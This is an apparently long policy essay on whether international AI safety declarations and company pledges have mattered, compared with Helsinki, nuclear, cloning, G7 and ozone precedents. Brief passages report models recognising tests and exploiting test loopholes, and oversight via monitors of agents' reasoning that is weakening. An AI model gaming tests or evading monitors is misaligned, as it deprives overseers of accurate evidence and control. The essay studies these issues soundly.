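|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | Nvidia | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

These scores measure what a company has written down, so they can be higher or lower than its actual practices deserve. The standard is also deliberately high, since aviation had decades of accidents to learn from. This helps explain why OpenAI scored 83% on the White House pledges and 33% here.

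But the researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. This is a fairer test, because each of those practices had already been promised by at least one AI company.

The frameworks were weakest in areas that matter for catastrophic risk. No company scored above 10% for finding risks that nobody has thought of yet. All scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words like "severe" without defining them. Ministers at Seoul had also put off defining "severe". Most of the companies also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", so outsiders could not tell whether they had broken a promise.

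The case of xAI shows that a threshold may mean little when the company that set it can remove it. The company's draft framework of February 2025 included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds on hacking tests. In August it published a final framework that omitted the thresholds. xAI had also promised to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests.

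By 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some had made a pause depend on what their competitors do. For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

Such a condition makes sense in a stag hunt, where holding back alone is the worst outcome, but the companies' Seoul promise did not include it. The Seoul text does let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Stelling and colleagues complain that companies often revise their frameworks without such an explanation, so outsiders cannot tell a sensible update from a retreat.

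Anthropic got the highest overall grade in the index, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. Four of the nine companies, including the three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, which customers can adapt with their own safety controls. This complaint is fair for some of the grades, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised in 2024.

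### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025 sixty UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. The signatories also objected that Google had been slow to say whether any government body had tested the model.

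Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's institute, had examined the model. Google had earlier described the March release as experimental.

The wording of the commitments makes it hard to decide who was right. Companies promised to be open about how they apply their frameworks and to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, but they did not promise to do so by the day of release. Google could therefore publish the details in April, a month after release, and still say it had complied, but that was too late for anyone deciding in March whether to use the model.

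Still, the episode shows that a voluntary promise can have some effect. It gave politicians a text to quote, and Google, one of the world's largest companies, thought it worth answering. The company faced no penalty beyond some bad publicity.

### Where promises became law

California law now requires some of what companies promised at Seoul. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, a deadline the Seoul text did not set. The law also defines catastrophic risk, which governments at Bletchley did not, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model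 helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, which is tiny for companies of this size. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The law also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a statement that they "may consider" something is hard to violate.

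The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risks". Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, a far heavier penalty than California's. Meta has refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

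Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 originated in the Bletchley Declaration. The EU set out its approach in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the Act in 2021, more than two years before the declaration. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them disclosed enough. Companies started this practice themselves, and the Seoul pledge spread it from three companies to twelve. The pledge deserves some credit for the California law, because legislators find it easier to require something that most of an industry already does.

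The laws seem to have influenced companies more than the pledge did. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as European and American legal deadlines approached. When companies signed the pledge in May 2024, Bengio said in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

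Britain, which hosted the first summit and co-chaired the second, has passed no such law. Labour promised binding rules while in opposition and won the July 2024 election. Peter Kyle, who had criticised Sunak's refusal to rush, became technology secretary and held the post for 14 months without introducing a bill. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the new government had yet to fill the gap it had promised to address, and by December 2026 it still hadn't. Britain was the country where regulation was most likely to follow a declaration, so its inaction suggests that declaring a danger doesn't reliably lead to regulation.

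### How to tell whether the declarations mattered

A summit and its declaration can have separate effects. Britain would probably have launched its institute and commissioned Bengio's report even if the delegates at Bletchley had endorsed nothing. Records of officials using the declaration's words to win an argument they had been losing, for instance over a testing budget, would be evidence that the declaration itself had an effect. So would a government that made its first AI safety plans after endorsing the declaration, while a similar government that stayed away made none. Kenya would be worth studying because it has no leading AI developer but became a founding member of the network of institutes.

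The available evidence is weaker than that. The scope of the second scientific report follows the declaration's wording, and the network grew out of the Seoul annex with nearly the same members. At a meeting on AI cooperation in July 2026, Tanner and colleagues heard participants say that international forums were converging on a shared list of AI risks, partly because of Bengio's report and a newer one from the United Nations. Sunak had wanted Bletchley to help bring about this kind of agreement. But the participants credited the reports, and only part of that credit can go to a declaration.

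Other evidence suggests that governments' priorities have not changed much. The United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Most groups put safety first, but governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries to develop and use AI) first.

### Have safeguards kept pace?

AI models became harder to test while governments were writing declarations. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release.

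The United Nations' scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, published its first report in July. In an accompanying statement, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he said that AI capabilities were "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". He added that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as it became more capable. The panel also said that governments need evidence before they act but may get clear evidence only when it is too late.

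Safeguards on the leading companies' own models also protect the public for less time than they used to. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best recent open models, which anybody can download, match the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A company can block dangerous requests to a model on its own servers, but not requests to an equally capable model that somebody else has published.

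The other severe risk that ministers named at Seoul was that a model might evade human oversight. Developers now often use a second AI model to read an agent's actions and written reasoning so that they can block a harmful step in time. This works only if the reasoning is readable and accurate enough to reveal what the agent is doing. The institute warned in May 2026 that such oversight was likely to erode unless developers acted to protect it. In December its researchers reported that, in tests of frontier models before release, many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

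## What happened after earlier non-binding agreements on grave subjects?

The AI declarations are about three years old, too recent for some of their possible effects to be visible. Older non-binding agreements on grave subjects have had decades to work or fail. People most often cite the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, largely because it seems to have succeeded, so a fair comparison also needs declarations that achieved little. Researchers have also scored how often governments keep their G7 and G20 summit promises, and the scores are surprisingly high.

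### The Helsinki Final Act

On 1 August 1975 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every country in Europe signed the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975). They made clear that it was not a treaty by writing that it was "not eligible for registration" under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, which requires governments to register their treaties.

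The Final Act was a bargain. The Soviet Union wanted Western governments to accept the borders that the Second World War had left in Europe, and it got a principle on the "inviolability of frontiers". Western and neutral governments got a principle on human rights. It was the seventh of ten, and the sixth barred intervention in other states' internal affairs. Many observers expected the Soviet government to cite the sixth principle in response to any complaint under the seventh.

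The governments were more specific in a part of the text that diplomats called Basket 3. According to an American briefing paper in the Ford Library, it included family reunification, marriages between people from different countries, access to printed and broadcast information, and working conditions for journalists. Officials could check many of these points case by case, for example by finding out whether a particular woman had permission to join her husband abroad.

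The governments also promised to publish the Final Act at home, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a small group of other dissidents in Moscow began collecting evidence of violations and sending it to the governments that had signed. Dissidents founded similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. The Czechoslovak dissidents behind Charter 77, including Václav Havel, cited the Final Act in their manifesto of January 1977.

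Soviet police arrested Orlov the following month, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp. By September 1982 the Moscow group had so few members still free that they dissolved it. Anyone judging the Final Act by compliance at that point would have called it a failure.

Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the non-binding Helsinki Final Act contributed directly to the end of communist rule. It gave scattered dissidents a common platform and changed what Eastern and Western governments talked about. Review meetings in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna gave Western diplomats repeated chances to raise the dissidents' evidence, and the US Congress set up a monitoring commission in 1976. The Soviet government wanted trade and arms control with the West, so it had to keep defending its treatment of prisoners. When the Vienna meeting ended in January 1989, it accepted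 a procedure that let one state demand answers from another about individual cases.

Historians have several other explanations for the collapse. The Soviet economy was stagnating, and Poland and Hungary were deep in debt to Western banks. Poland's Solidarity movement grew out of strikes in 1980 and drew strength from the Catholic Church. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent troops into Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who had loosened controls at home, declined to do so when eastern European governments began to fall in 1989. Others credit American military pressure or nationalism within the Soviet republics. Even the Charter 77 dissidents cited two binding United Nations human rights treaties alongside the Final Act. Those treaties had recently come into force in Czechoslovakia, so the Final Act's own effect on the dissidents is hard to separate from theirs.

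Albania was the one European communist state that refused to take part in the Helsinki conference, yet communist rule ended there too, in the early 1990s. Its regime fell after those of its neighbours, and their example clearly mattered, but the case shows that a regime could collapse without having signed the Helsinki agreement.

Gorbachev's decision not to use force probably mattered more than any text. Thomas's argument is more persuasive about the years before that, when the Final Act made repression more embarrassing and helped dissidents find one another. Some of them and their allies, including Havel, took power in 1989.

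### "A nuclear war cannot be won"

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985. In their joint statement (Reagan Library, 1985), they agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They added that any conflict between their countries could have "catastrophic consequences", and that neither side would seek military superiority. Reagan had already used the sentence about nuclear war in his State of the Union address in January 1984, so only the Soviet leader's agreement to it was new.

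At a summit in December 1987, the two men signed a treaty eliminating all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Their statement at the summit, printed in the Los Angeles Times as *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement* (1987), repeated the sentence. A treaty cutting long-range weapons followed in 1991.

The 1985 statement was less powerful than this sequence suggests. Negotiators had resumed talks in March 1985, eight months before the leaders met. The next summit, at Reykjavik in 1986, broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile defence system. The missile treaty became possible after Gorbachev agreed in February 1987 to negotiate it separately from that dispute, and the 1985 statement does not explain his decision.

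The Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva* (2020) calls the joint statement an important milestone on the way to ending the Cold War, although the foundation has an interest in its founder's reputation. The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, judges that the summit mattered mainly as "a fundamental learning experience". The leaders also agreed in principle to halve their strategic weapons and to speed up the talks, which gave officials more to work on than the statement's famous sentence did.

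The sentence may still have helped. A leader who believes that nobody can win a nuclear war has less use for an advantage in missiles, and each government had reason to doubt that the other believed it. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev repeatedly stressed the anti-war part of the statement when he got home and played down the quarrel over missile defence. That is modest evidence that he found the sentence useful in Soviet politics.

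Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the sentence in June 2021, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States affirmed it together for the first time. In the same statement, reprinted by the campaign group Coventry City of Peace as *P5 Joint Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), the five also called avoiding war between nuclear powers one of their "foremost responsibilities".

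Kimball (2022), writing for the Arms Control Association, thought the five governments behind the P5 statement wanted a good atmosphere for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and questioned whether they had the will to follow up on the statement. Moniz and Nunn (2022) welcomed it but wrote that leaders now had to instruct their governments to act.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, seven weeks after the statement. Three days later Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto a higher state of readiness. When the delayed review conference met in August, Russia blocked its final document.

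The invasion did not, strictly speaking, breach the January statement, because the five governments had written about war between nuclear powers and Ukraine is not one. They had also written that nuclear weapons should "deter aggression", so Moscow could claim that its threats served to deter NATO from intervening. The statement can be read to allow nuclear threats during a war of conquest, so it is a weak restraint. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in the war, but fear of retaliation explains that at least as well as the statement does.

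In 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They were already negotiating about specific weapons and wanted a result, and in 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. In January 2022 the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom repeated the statement, but the five had no such negotiation under way among them. Russia had already massed an army on Ukraine's border, and it invaded the next month.

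### The cloning declaration

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning human beings. Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, which is cloning to produce a baby. They disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists create cloned embryos to obtain stem cells for research or treatment. Some governments refused to ban reproductive cloning unless therapeutic cloning was banned too. In November 2004 the UN General Assembly's legal committee decided to work on a declaration instead, to avoid a divisive vote on a treaty.

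States were still divided after the change of form. The committee approved a draft in February 2005 by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions (United Nations, *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly*, 2005). The full Assembly adopted it in March by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (United Nations, 2005). Many delegations were absent, and fewer than half of the 191 member states voted for it. Britain, China, France, India, Japan and South Korea, which all had active research in the field, voted against.

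The declaration calls on governments to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. "Inasmuch as" could mean "because", in which case governments should ban every kind of cloning, or "to the extent that", in which case each government can decide which kinds are incompatible with human dignity. China, India and Britain voted against the text because they feared people would read it as a total ban. South Africa, which abstained, thought the ambiguity was deliberate and said that therapeutic cloning was consistent with the declaration.

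The lack of consensus lost the declaration the support of a country whose policy it matched. Norway's law banned both kinds of cloning, but Norway voted against the declaration because the text did not reflect the views of all states.

Several governments told the Assembly that the declaration would change nothing. Japan's representative said it would not affect Japanese law, and Britain's called it a weak political statement that would not affect British support for stem cell research. Times Higher Education's *UN resolution against human cloning lacks political weight, say opponents* (2005) had reported after the committee vote that opponents expected it to have little effect. That May, scientists in Newcastle announced that they had cloned a human embryo under a British licence.

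The declaration had little visible effect even on its supporters. Australia voted for it in March 2005, but its parliament legalised therapeutic cloning in December 2006. The United States also voted for it but did not pass a federal ban on cloning afterwards. Germany, another supporter, had already banned cloning in 1990, so it did not need to change its law.

Nearly all governments could have agreed to ban reproductive cloning, but they gave up that narrow promise for a broader one that divided them. The negotiators at Bletchley made the opposite choice and kept everyone's support with a text in which governments promised very little.

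### How often governments keep summit promises

Since 1996, researchers and students at the University of Toronto have checked whether G7 governments do what their leaders promise at summits, and later began doing the same for the G20. These promises are political commitments, mostly on economics, energy, health and security.

For each promise they select, the researchers give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised. They average the scores (S) and convert the result to a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1). If every government had started work on its promises but completed none, the average would be 0 and the published figure would be 50%.

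The early research used a different scale. George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored 209 economic promises from the first fifteen summits. *G8 Summits and Compliance* (Kokotsis and Daniels, 1999) reports the average as 0.317, or roughly a third of what leaders had promised. The later formula converts that average to 66%.

| Promises | Number scored | Average, from −1 to +1 | As a percentage, by the later formula |
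|---|---|---|---|
| G7 summits, 1975–1989 | 209 | +0.32 | 66% |
| G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro, 2024 | 13 of 174 | +0.40 | 70% |
| G7 summit in Kananaskis, 2025 | 20 of 148 | +0.61 | 80% |

The 2024 results come from *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025), and the 2025 results from *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026). The rows are not strictly comparable, because the early researchers used fractions as well as whole numbers and mostly measured economic outcomes. But the first row shows that the same record can be described as either "a third" or "two thirds".

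Vague promises are easy to keep under this system. At Kananaskis the leaders promised to take "actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", and all eight members, counting the European Union, scored +1. Reiterating "our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East" earned them 81%. Their lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria, probably in part because a promise to produce a specific document leaves little room for partial compliance.

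The method does not establish that the summit caused anything. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) does not require "strict causality", so a government that fulfils a promise by chance may still count as complying. When researchers choose which promises to score, they may also favour those that a government could make progress on within a year and those with plenty of public information. Both preferences could raise the average score, though counting missing evidence as −1 lowers it.

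The manual tries to adjust for ambition. It classifies a promise as ambitious if the verb commits governments to do more than before, and reports 78% compliance with the ambitious promises of 2025 and 35% with the others. Most of that gap exists because the method halves the scores of the unambitious promises, which averaged about 70% before the halving. The verb is also a poor guide to difficulty, since "promote" counts as ambitious and governments can promote almost anything with little effort.

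Kirchner (2016), in *The G20 and Global Governance*, tested whether countries' compliance with G20 commitments predicted later changes in their policies. He compared their compliance scores for 2008 to 2013 with an index of economic freedom from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Countries that rated well on the index in 2008 tended to comply more afterwards, but compliance did not predict later improvement in their ratings. Kirchner concluded that cooperation is "a symptom, not a cause" of good policy at home.

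The index is an awkward yardstick for this purpose. It rewards light regulation and low public spending, whereas G20 leaders responded to the financial crisis of 2008 by promising tighter rules for banks and more spending. A government could lose points for doing exactly what it had promised. Kirchner's best example is simpler. In November 2008 the G20 leaders promised not to raise new barriers to trade, and their countries then accounted for more than half of the thousands of protectionist measures that governments introduced worldwide. (Defenders reply that trade barriers rose far more in the 1930s, when no such promise existed.)

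### Did governments promise only what they would have done anyway?

Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other treaty scholars had earlier found that states mostly comply with treaties, although hardly anybody punishes them for breaches. They inferred that breaches come mainly from unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that help and openness improve compliance more than punishment does.

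In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is high but reject the inference that cooperation is therefore going well. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets has hurt the school orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and in a district that made no cuts. She hears few in either district and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler.

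Governments seldom spend months negotiating an agreement they expect to break, so most existing agreements suit the governments that made them. A high rate of compliance alone therefore cannot show whether states keep difficult promises without any threat of punishment or rarely make such promises.

Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Their example is two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the shared benefit. In their model, the threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

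Their evidence from arms control mostly fits their argument. Under the interim agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers they already had or were building. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have let their stocks of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70%. The great powers negotiated a much more ambitious naval treaty in Washington in the early 1920s, and they often broke it. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and Japan cheated systematically and often in secret.

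The 1987 missile treaty and the 1991 cuts in long-range weapons look like exceptions, because they were deep but had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that Soviet politics were changing so much that nobody can say what the Soviet Union would have built without the agreements. This is fair, but it makes their theory hard to test, since a state that accepts a deep agreement has often changed in other ways too.

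The early G7 research partly addresses the selection problem. Von Furstenberg and Daniels compared leaders' promises with OECD economic forecasts from about the same time, which gave them an independent estimate of what would have happened anyway. They found that the promises were ambitious and that governments had partly kept them. The Toronto reports have no such benchmark, and neither does anyone scoring the AI declarations.

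The selection problem is greater for declarations than for treaties, because a government that wants an easy promise can ask for the words "as appropriate". Governments have kept their easy promise to support a scientific report on AI, but they have not produced the shared risk thresholds discussed in Seoul, which might have obliged some of them to stop a company from releasing a model. If Downs and colleagues are right, we learn more about the limits of cooperation from the missing thresholds than from the report.

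The Helsinki Final Act fits this argument less well. The Soviet government promised far more than it meant to deliver and broke its promises for a decade, yet they seem to have had consequences. Downs and colleagues were writing about states that restrain one another, but some of the pressure on Moscow came from its own citizens.

### What separated the cases

Three things seem to have mattered most: wording specific enough to make a breach clear, later meetings that revisited the promises, and people inside a country who could use the text against their own government.

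| | Specific promises | Follow-up | People at home able to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | Yes, on families, travel and information | Yes, reviews in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna | Yes, at great personal risk |
| Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 | Few | Yes, arms talks and further summits | To some extent |
| Cloning, 2005 | No, the central clause had two meanings | No regular review | Hardly, since both sides could quote it |
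| Five nuclear powers, 2022 | No | A conference that ended without agreement | Hardly, least of all in Russia |
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Few, mostly in Seoul | Further summits, but no review of each country's record | Yes in democracies, though the text gives them little to quote |

These are judgements about a few cases, and other people might choose different ones, but early G7 research gives some independent support for the value of follow-up. Kokotsis and Daniels scored promises made between 1988 and 1995 on a scale from −100% to +100%. The average net scores for the United States and Canada were 81% on assistance to Russia and 73% on poor countries' debt, but 34% on climate change and −13% on biodiversity. Finance ministries handled the first two subjects and had regular contact with one another, while the environment departments were newer and weaker.

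Governments have met repeatedly at AI summits but have done little to review whether earlier promises were kept. In Belgrade and Madrid, diplomats went back to the 1975 Helsinki Final Act and argued about who had broken it. At the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi, governments negotiated new texts on new themes, so a promise could lapse without anyone having to explain why. The pledges companies made in Seoul have had closer scrutiny, mostly from outside researchers.

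Plenty of people want to use the declarations. Sixty British parliamentarians complained that Google had broken its Seoul pledge, and campaigners in many countries can make similar complaints without risking a labour camp. The parliamentarians could quote a company's promise, but a British campaigner who accuses her own government of breaking the Bletchley Declaration has to rely on a resolution to act "as appropriate". Campaigners in China have far less freedom to complain at all.

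The Soviet Union also had a reason not to abandon the Helsinki agreement, even though the text embarrassed it, because the same text recognised Europe's borders. No AI declaration contains a comparable exchange. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration in Paris, with few visible consequences, and signed the one in New Delhi a year later.

Outsiders could not easily prove that either government had breached the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons, because launch systems are secret. The ministers' statement from Seoul was closer to the Helsinki pattern because it named dangers and made proposals due at the next summit, but the participants at that summit dropped the subject.

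## Is it useful to agree that a danger exists before agreeing what it is?

People can agree on what to do without agreeing why. Two vegetarians can share a kitchen even if one objects to killing animals and the other worries about the climate. In the 1990s the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, and argued that courts and governments depend on such agreements. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a famous example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that supporters of opposed ideologies had agreed on its list of rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

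In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI, though to disputes among researchers rather than governments. Some researchers worried about present problems such as biased algorithms, others about much more advanced systems, and the two groups competed for officials' attention. Stix and Maas suggested setting the theoretical argument aside when nobody is likely to win it soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. For instance, both groups might support norms against publishing research that is easy to misuse, one because it fears criminals and the other because it fears the open release of very advanced AI.

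The governments at Bletchley did almost the reverse, agreeing on a worry but leaving open what to do about it. Sunstein had noticed this kind of agreement too. People drafting a constitution can all vote for "freedom of speech" while disagreeing about whether it protects pornography, which leaves judges to settle the matter later. Stix and Maas warn that an agreement on vague principles can be a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario", because people stop arguing about their differences without getting any policy in return. The value of the Bletchley agreement therefore depends on whether it makes later, more specific agreements easier to reach.

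### The evidence dilemma

The main reason to start early is that clear evidence of a danger may arrive too late to be useful. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar problem in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, too much depends on it for them to change it easily.

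The panel's reasons are mostly about measurement. Developers design many of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Models sometimes memorise the answers to published tests, and some recognise when they are being tested. The tests also quickly become too easy. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

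None of this proves that the danger is real, since evidence could arrive late for an imaginary danger too. But it is a reason to look for evidence sooner and act on it faster. Suppose tests reveal a dangerous capability twelve months before it spreads beyond control. If governments need six months to agree that the problem deserves negotiation and twelve more to write rules, they will finish six months late. If they have already agreed on that, they will finish just in time. An early declaration could save up to six months in this example, but only if officials do not have to reopen the question of whether there is a danger, which they might have to do after two summits at which governments left out extreme risk.

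The panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It suggests responses such as harder tests that change over time, methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and monitoring after release, including incident reports. Governments could pay for all of these without deciding which danger they fear most.

### Ozone and climate

The protection of the ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent for agreeing on a danger first. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer in March 1985, although they had failed to agree on how to control CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted limits on spray cans, while the European Community wanted a cap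 on production capacity. Each side was proposing roughly the rule it already had at home.

The Vienna Convention was a framework agreement, in which states agree on a problem and a procedure but leave specific duties to later texts. It committed states to research and "appropriate measures" but did not require them to cut any chemical. Governments also passed a resolution asking the UN's environment programme to lead talks on CFCs and to call a conference, "if possible in 1987", to adopt controls. They met that date with the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, in which they agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later moved to an almost complete phase-out.

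Unlike the Bletchley Declaration, the Vienna Convention was a treaty, but its legal force is unlikely to explain how quickly governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol. They adopted the protocol a year before the convention entered into force in September 1988. The non-binding resolution probably mattered more, because it set a subject and a date. Ministers at Seoul made a quite similar plan, to have proposals on severe-risk thresholds ready for the Paris summit, but nobody at Paris followed it up.

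Governments also acted before scientists had settled every question. British researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference. Scientists still disputed its cause when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. About two weeks after the signing, scientists announced measurements that firmly linked the hole to chlorine from CFCs.

However, ozone was an unusually easy case. Few companies made CFCs, and in 1986 the largest, DuPont, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The United States had restricted CFCs in spray cans since 1978, so American companies stood to gain if foreign rivals were restricted too. The ozone hole also frightened the public. Something like the Montreal Protocol might therefore have happened without the Vienna Convention, though perhaps later.

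Governments took the same approach to climate change in 1992, with much less success. They promised in a framework convention to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define "dangerous". In 1997 they agreed on emission limits for richer countries in the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified. No treaty set a global temperature goal until the Paris Agreement of 2015. By then the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 50% higher than in 1990.

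| | Ozone | Climate | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First joint text on the danger | Vienna Convention, 1985 | Framework convention, 1992 | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 |
| Binding? | Yes | Yes | No |
| First international limits | 1987 | 1997, for richer countries | None by December 2026 |
| Who would have to change | A few chemical companies and their customers | Almost every industry | A few developers and their customers |
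| Substitutes | In sight | Expensive at the time | None with the same abilities |

AI resembles ozone in that few companies are involved. The panel reports that a single company has at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the production of advanced chips, so governments could enforce a limit at a few points. But substitutes are a bigger problem for AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) that people can build "controllable AI tools" that advance science and cure diseases. This is in effect a claim that a substitute exists, and it may be true for many uses. The panel finds that narrow systems bring measurable benefits when the task is well defined.

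Many customers want frontier models because they can do almost any task with little supervision, which is also what makes them dangerous. In this respect AI looks more like fossil fuels than like CFCs, whose ozone-destroying property was of no use to people who bought refrigerators.

### Two states that fear different things

A simplified example shows which measures depend on a shared view of the danger. State A mostly fears misuse, such as terrorists using a model to design a virus, while State B mostly fears loss of control. If nobody acts, State A expects losses of 100 from misuse and 10 from loss of control, and State B expects the reverse. These figures combine how likely each harm is with how bad it would be.

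A measure works only if both states adopt it. Suppose it prevents a share m of the losses from misuse and a share l of the losses from loss of control, and costs each state c. A state that expects to lose M to misuse and L to loss of control gains from the measure if mM + lL is greater than c. The percentages and costs below are invented.

| Measure | Misuse losses prevented | Loss-of-control losses prevented | Cost to each state | Net gain, State A | Net gain, State B |
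|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 10% | 10% | 3 | +8 | +8 |
| Shared testing | 15% | 15% | 6 | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| Identity checks on users | 40% | 0% | 8 | +32 | −4 |
| Limit on training | 5% | 50% | 20 | −10 | +30.5 |

Two states that worry about different dangers from AI both benefit from incident reporting and shared testing. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, a state worried about misuse wants a report because criminals could copy the method, and a state worried about loss of control wants the same report because the agent may have acted without instructions.

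The two states still need to agree that there is some serious danger. A State C that expected losses of only 10 from misuse and 10 from loss of control would refuse even the cheapest measure, incident reporting, because it would save 2 and cost 3. The best argument for a text like the Bletchley Declaration is that governments must fear some danger enough to accept the cost of reporting and testing, even if they disagree about which danger it is.

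A limit on training, by contrast, would benefit State B but leave State A worse off by its own estimates. State A would break even if 5 + 0.5L = 20, where L is its estimate of the losses from loss of control. It would therefore have to raise that estimate from 10 to 30, but it could still think State B's estimate of 100 is absurd.

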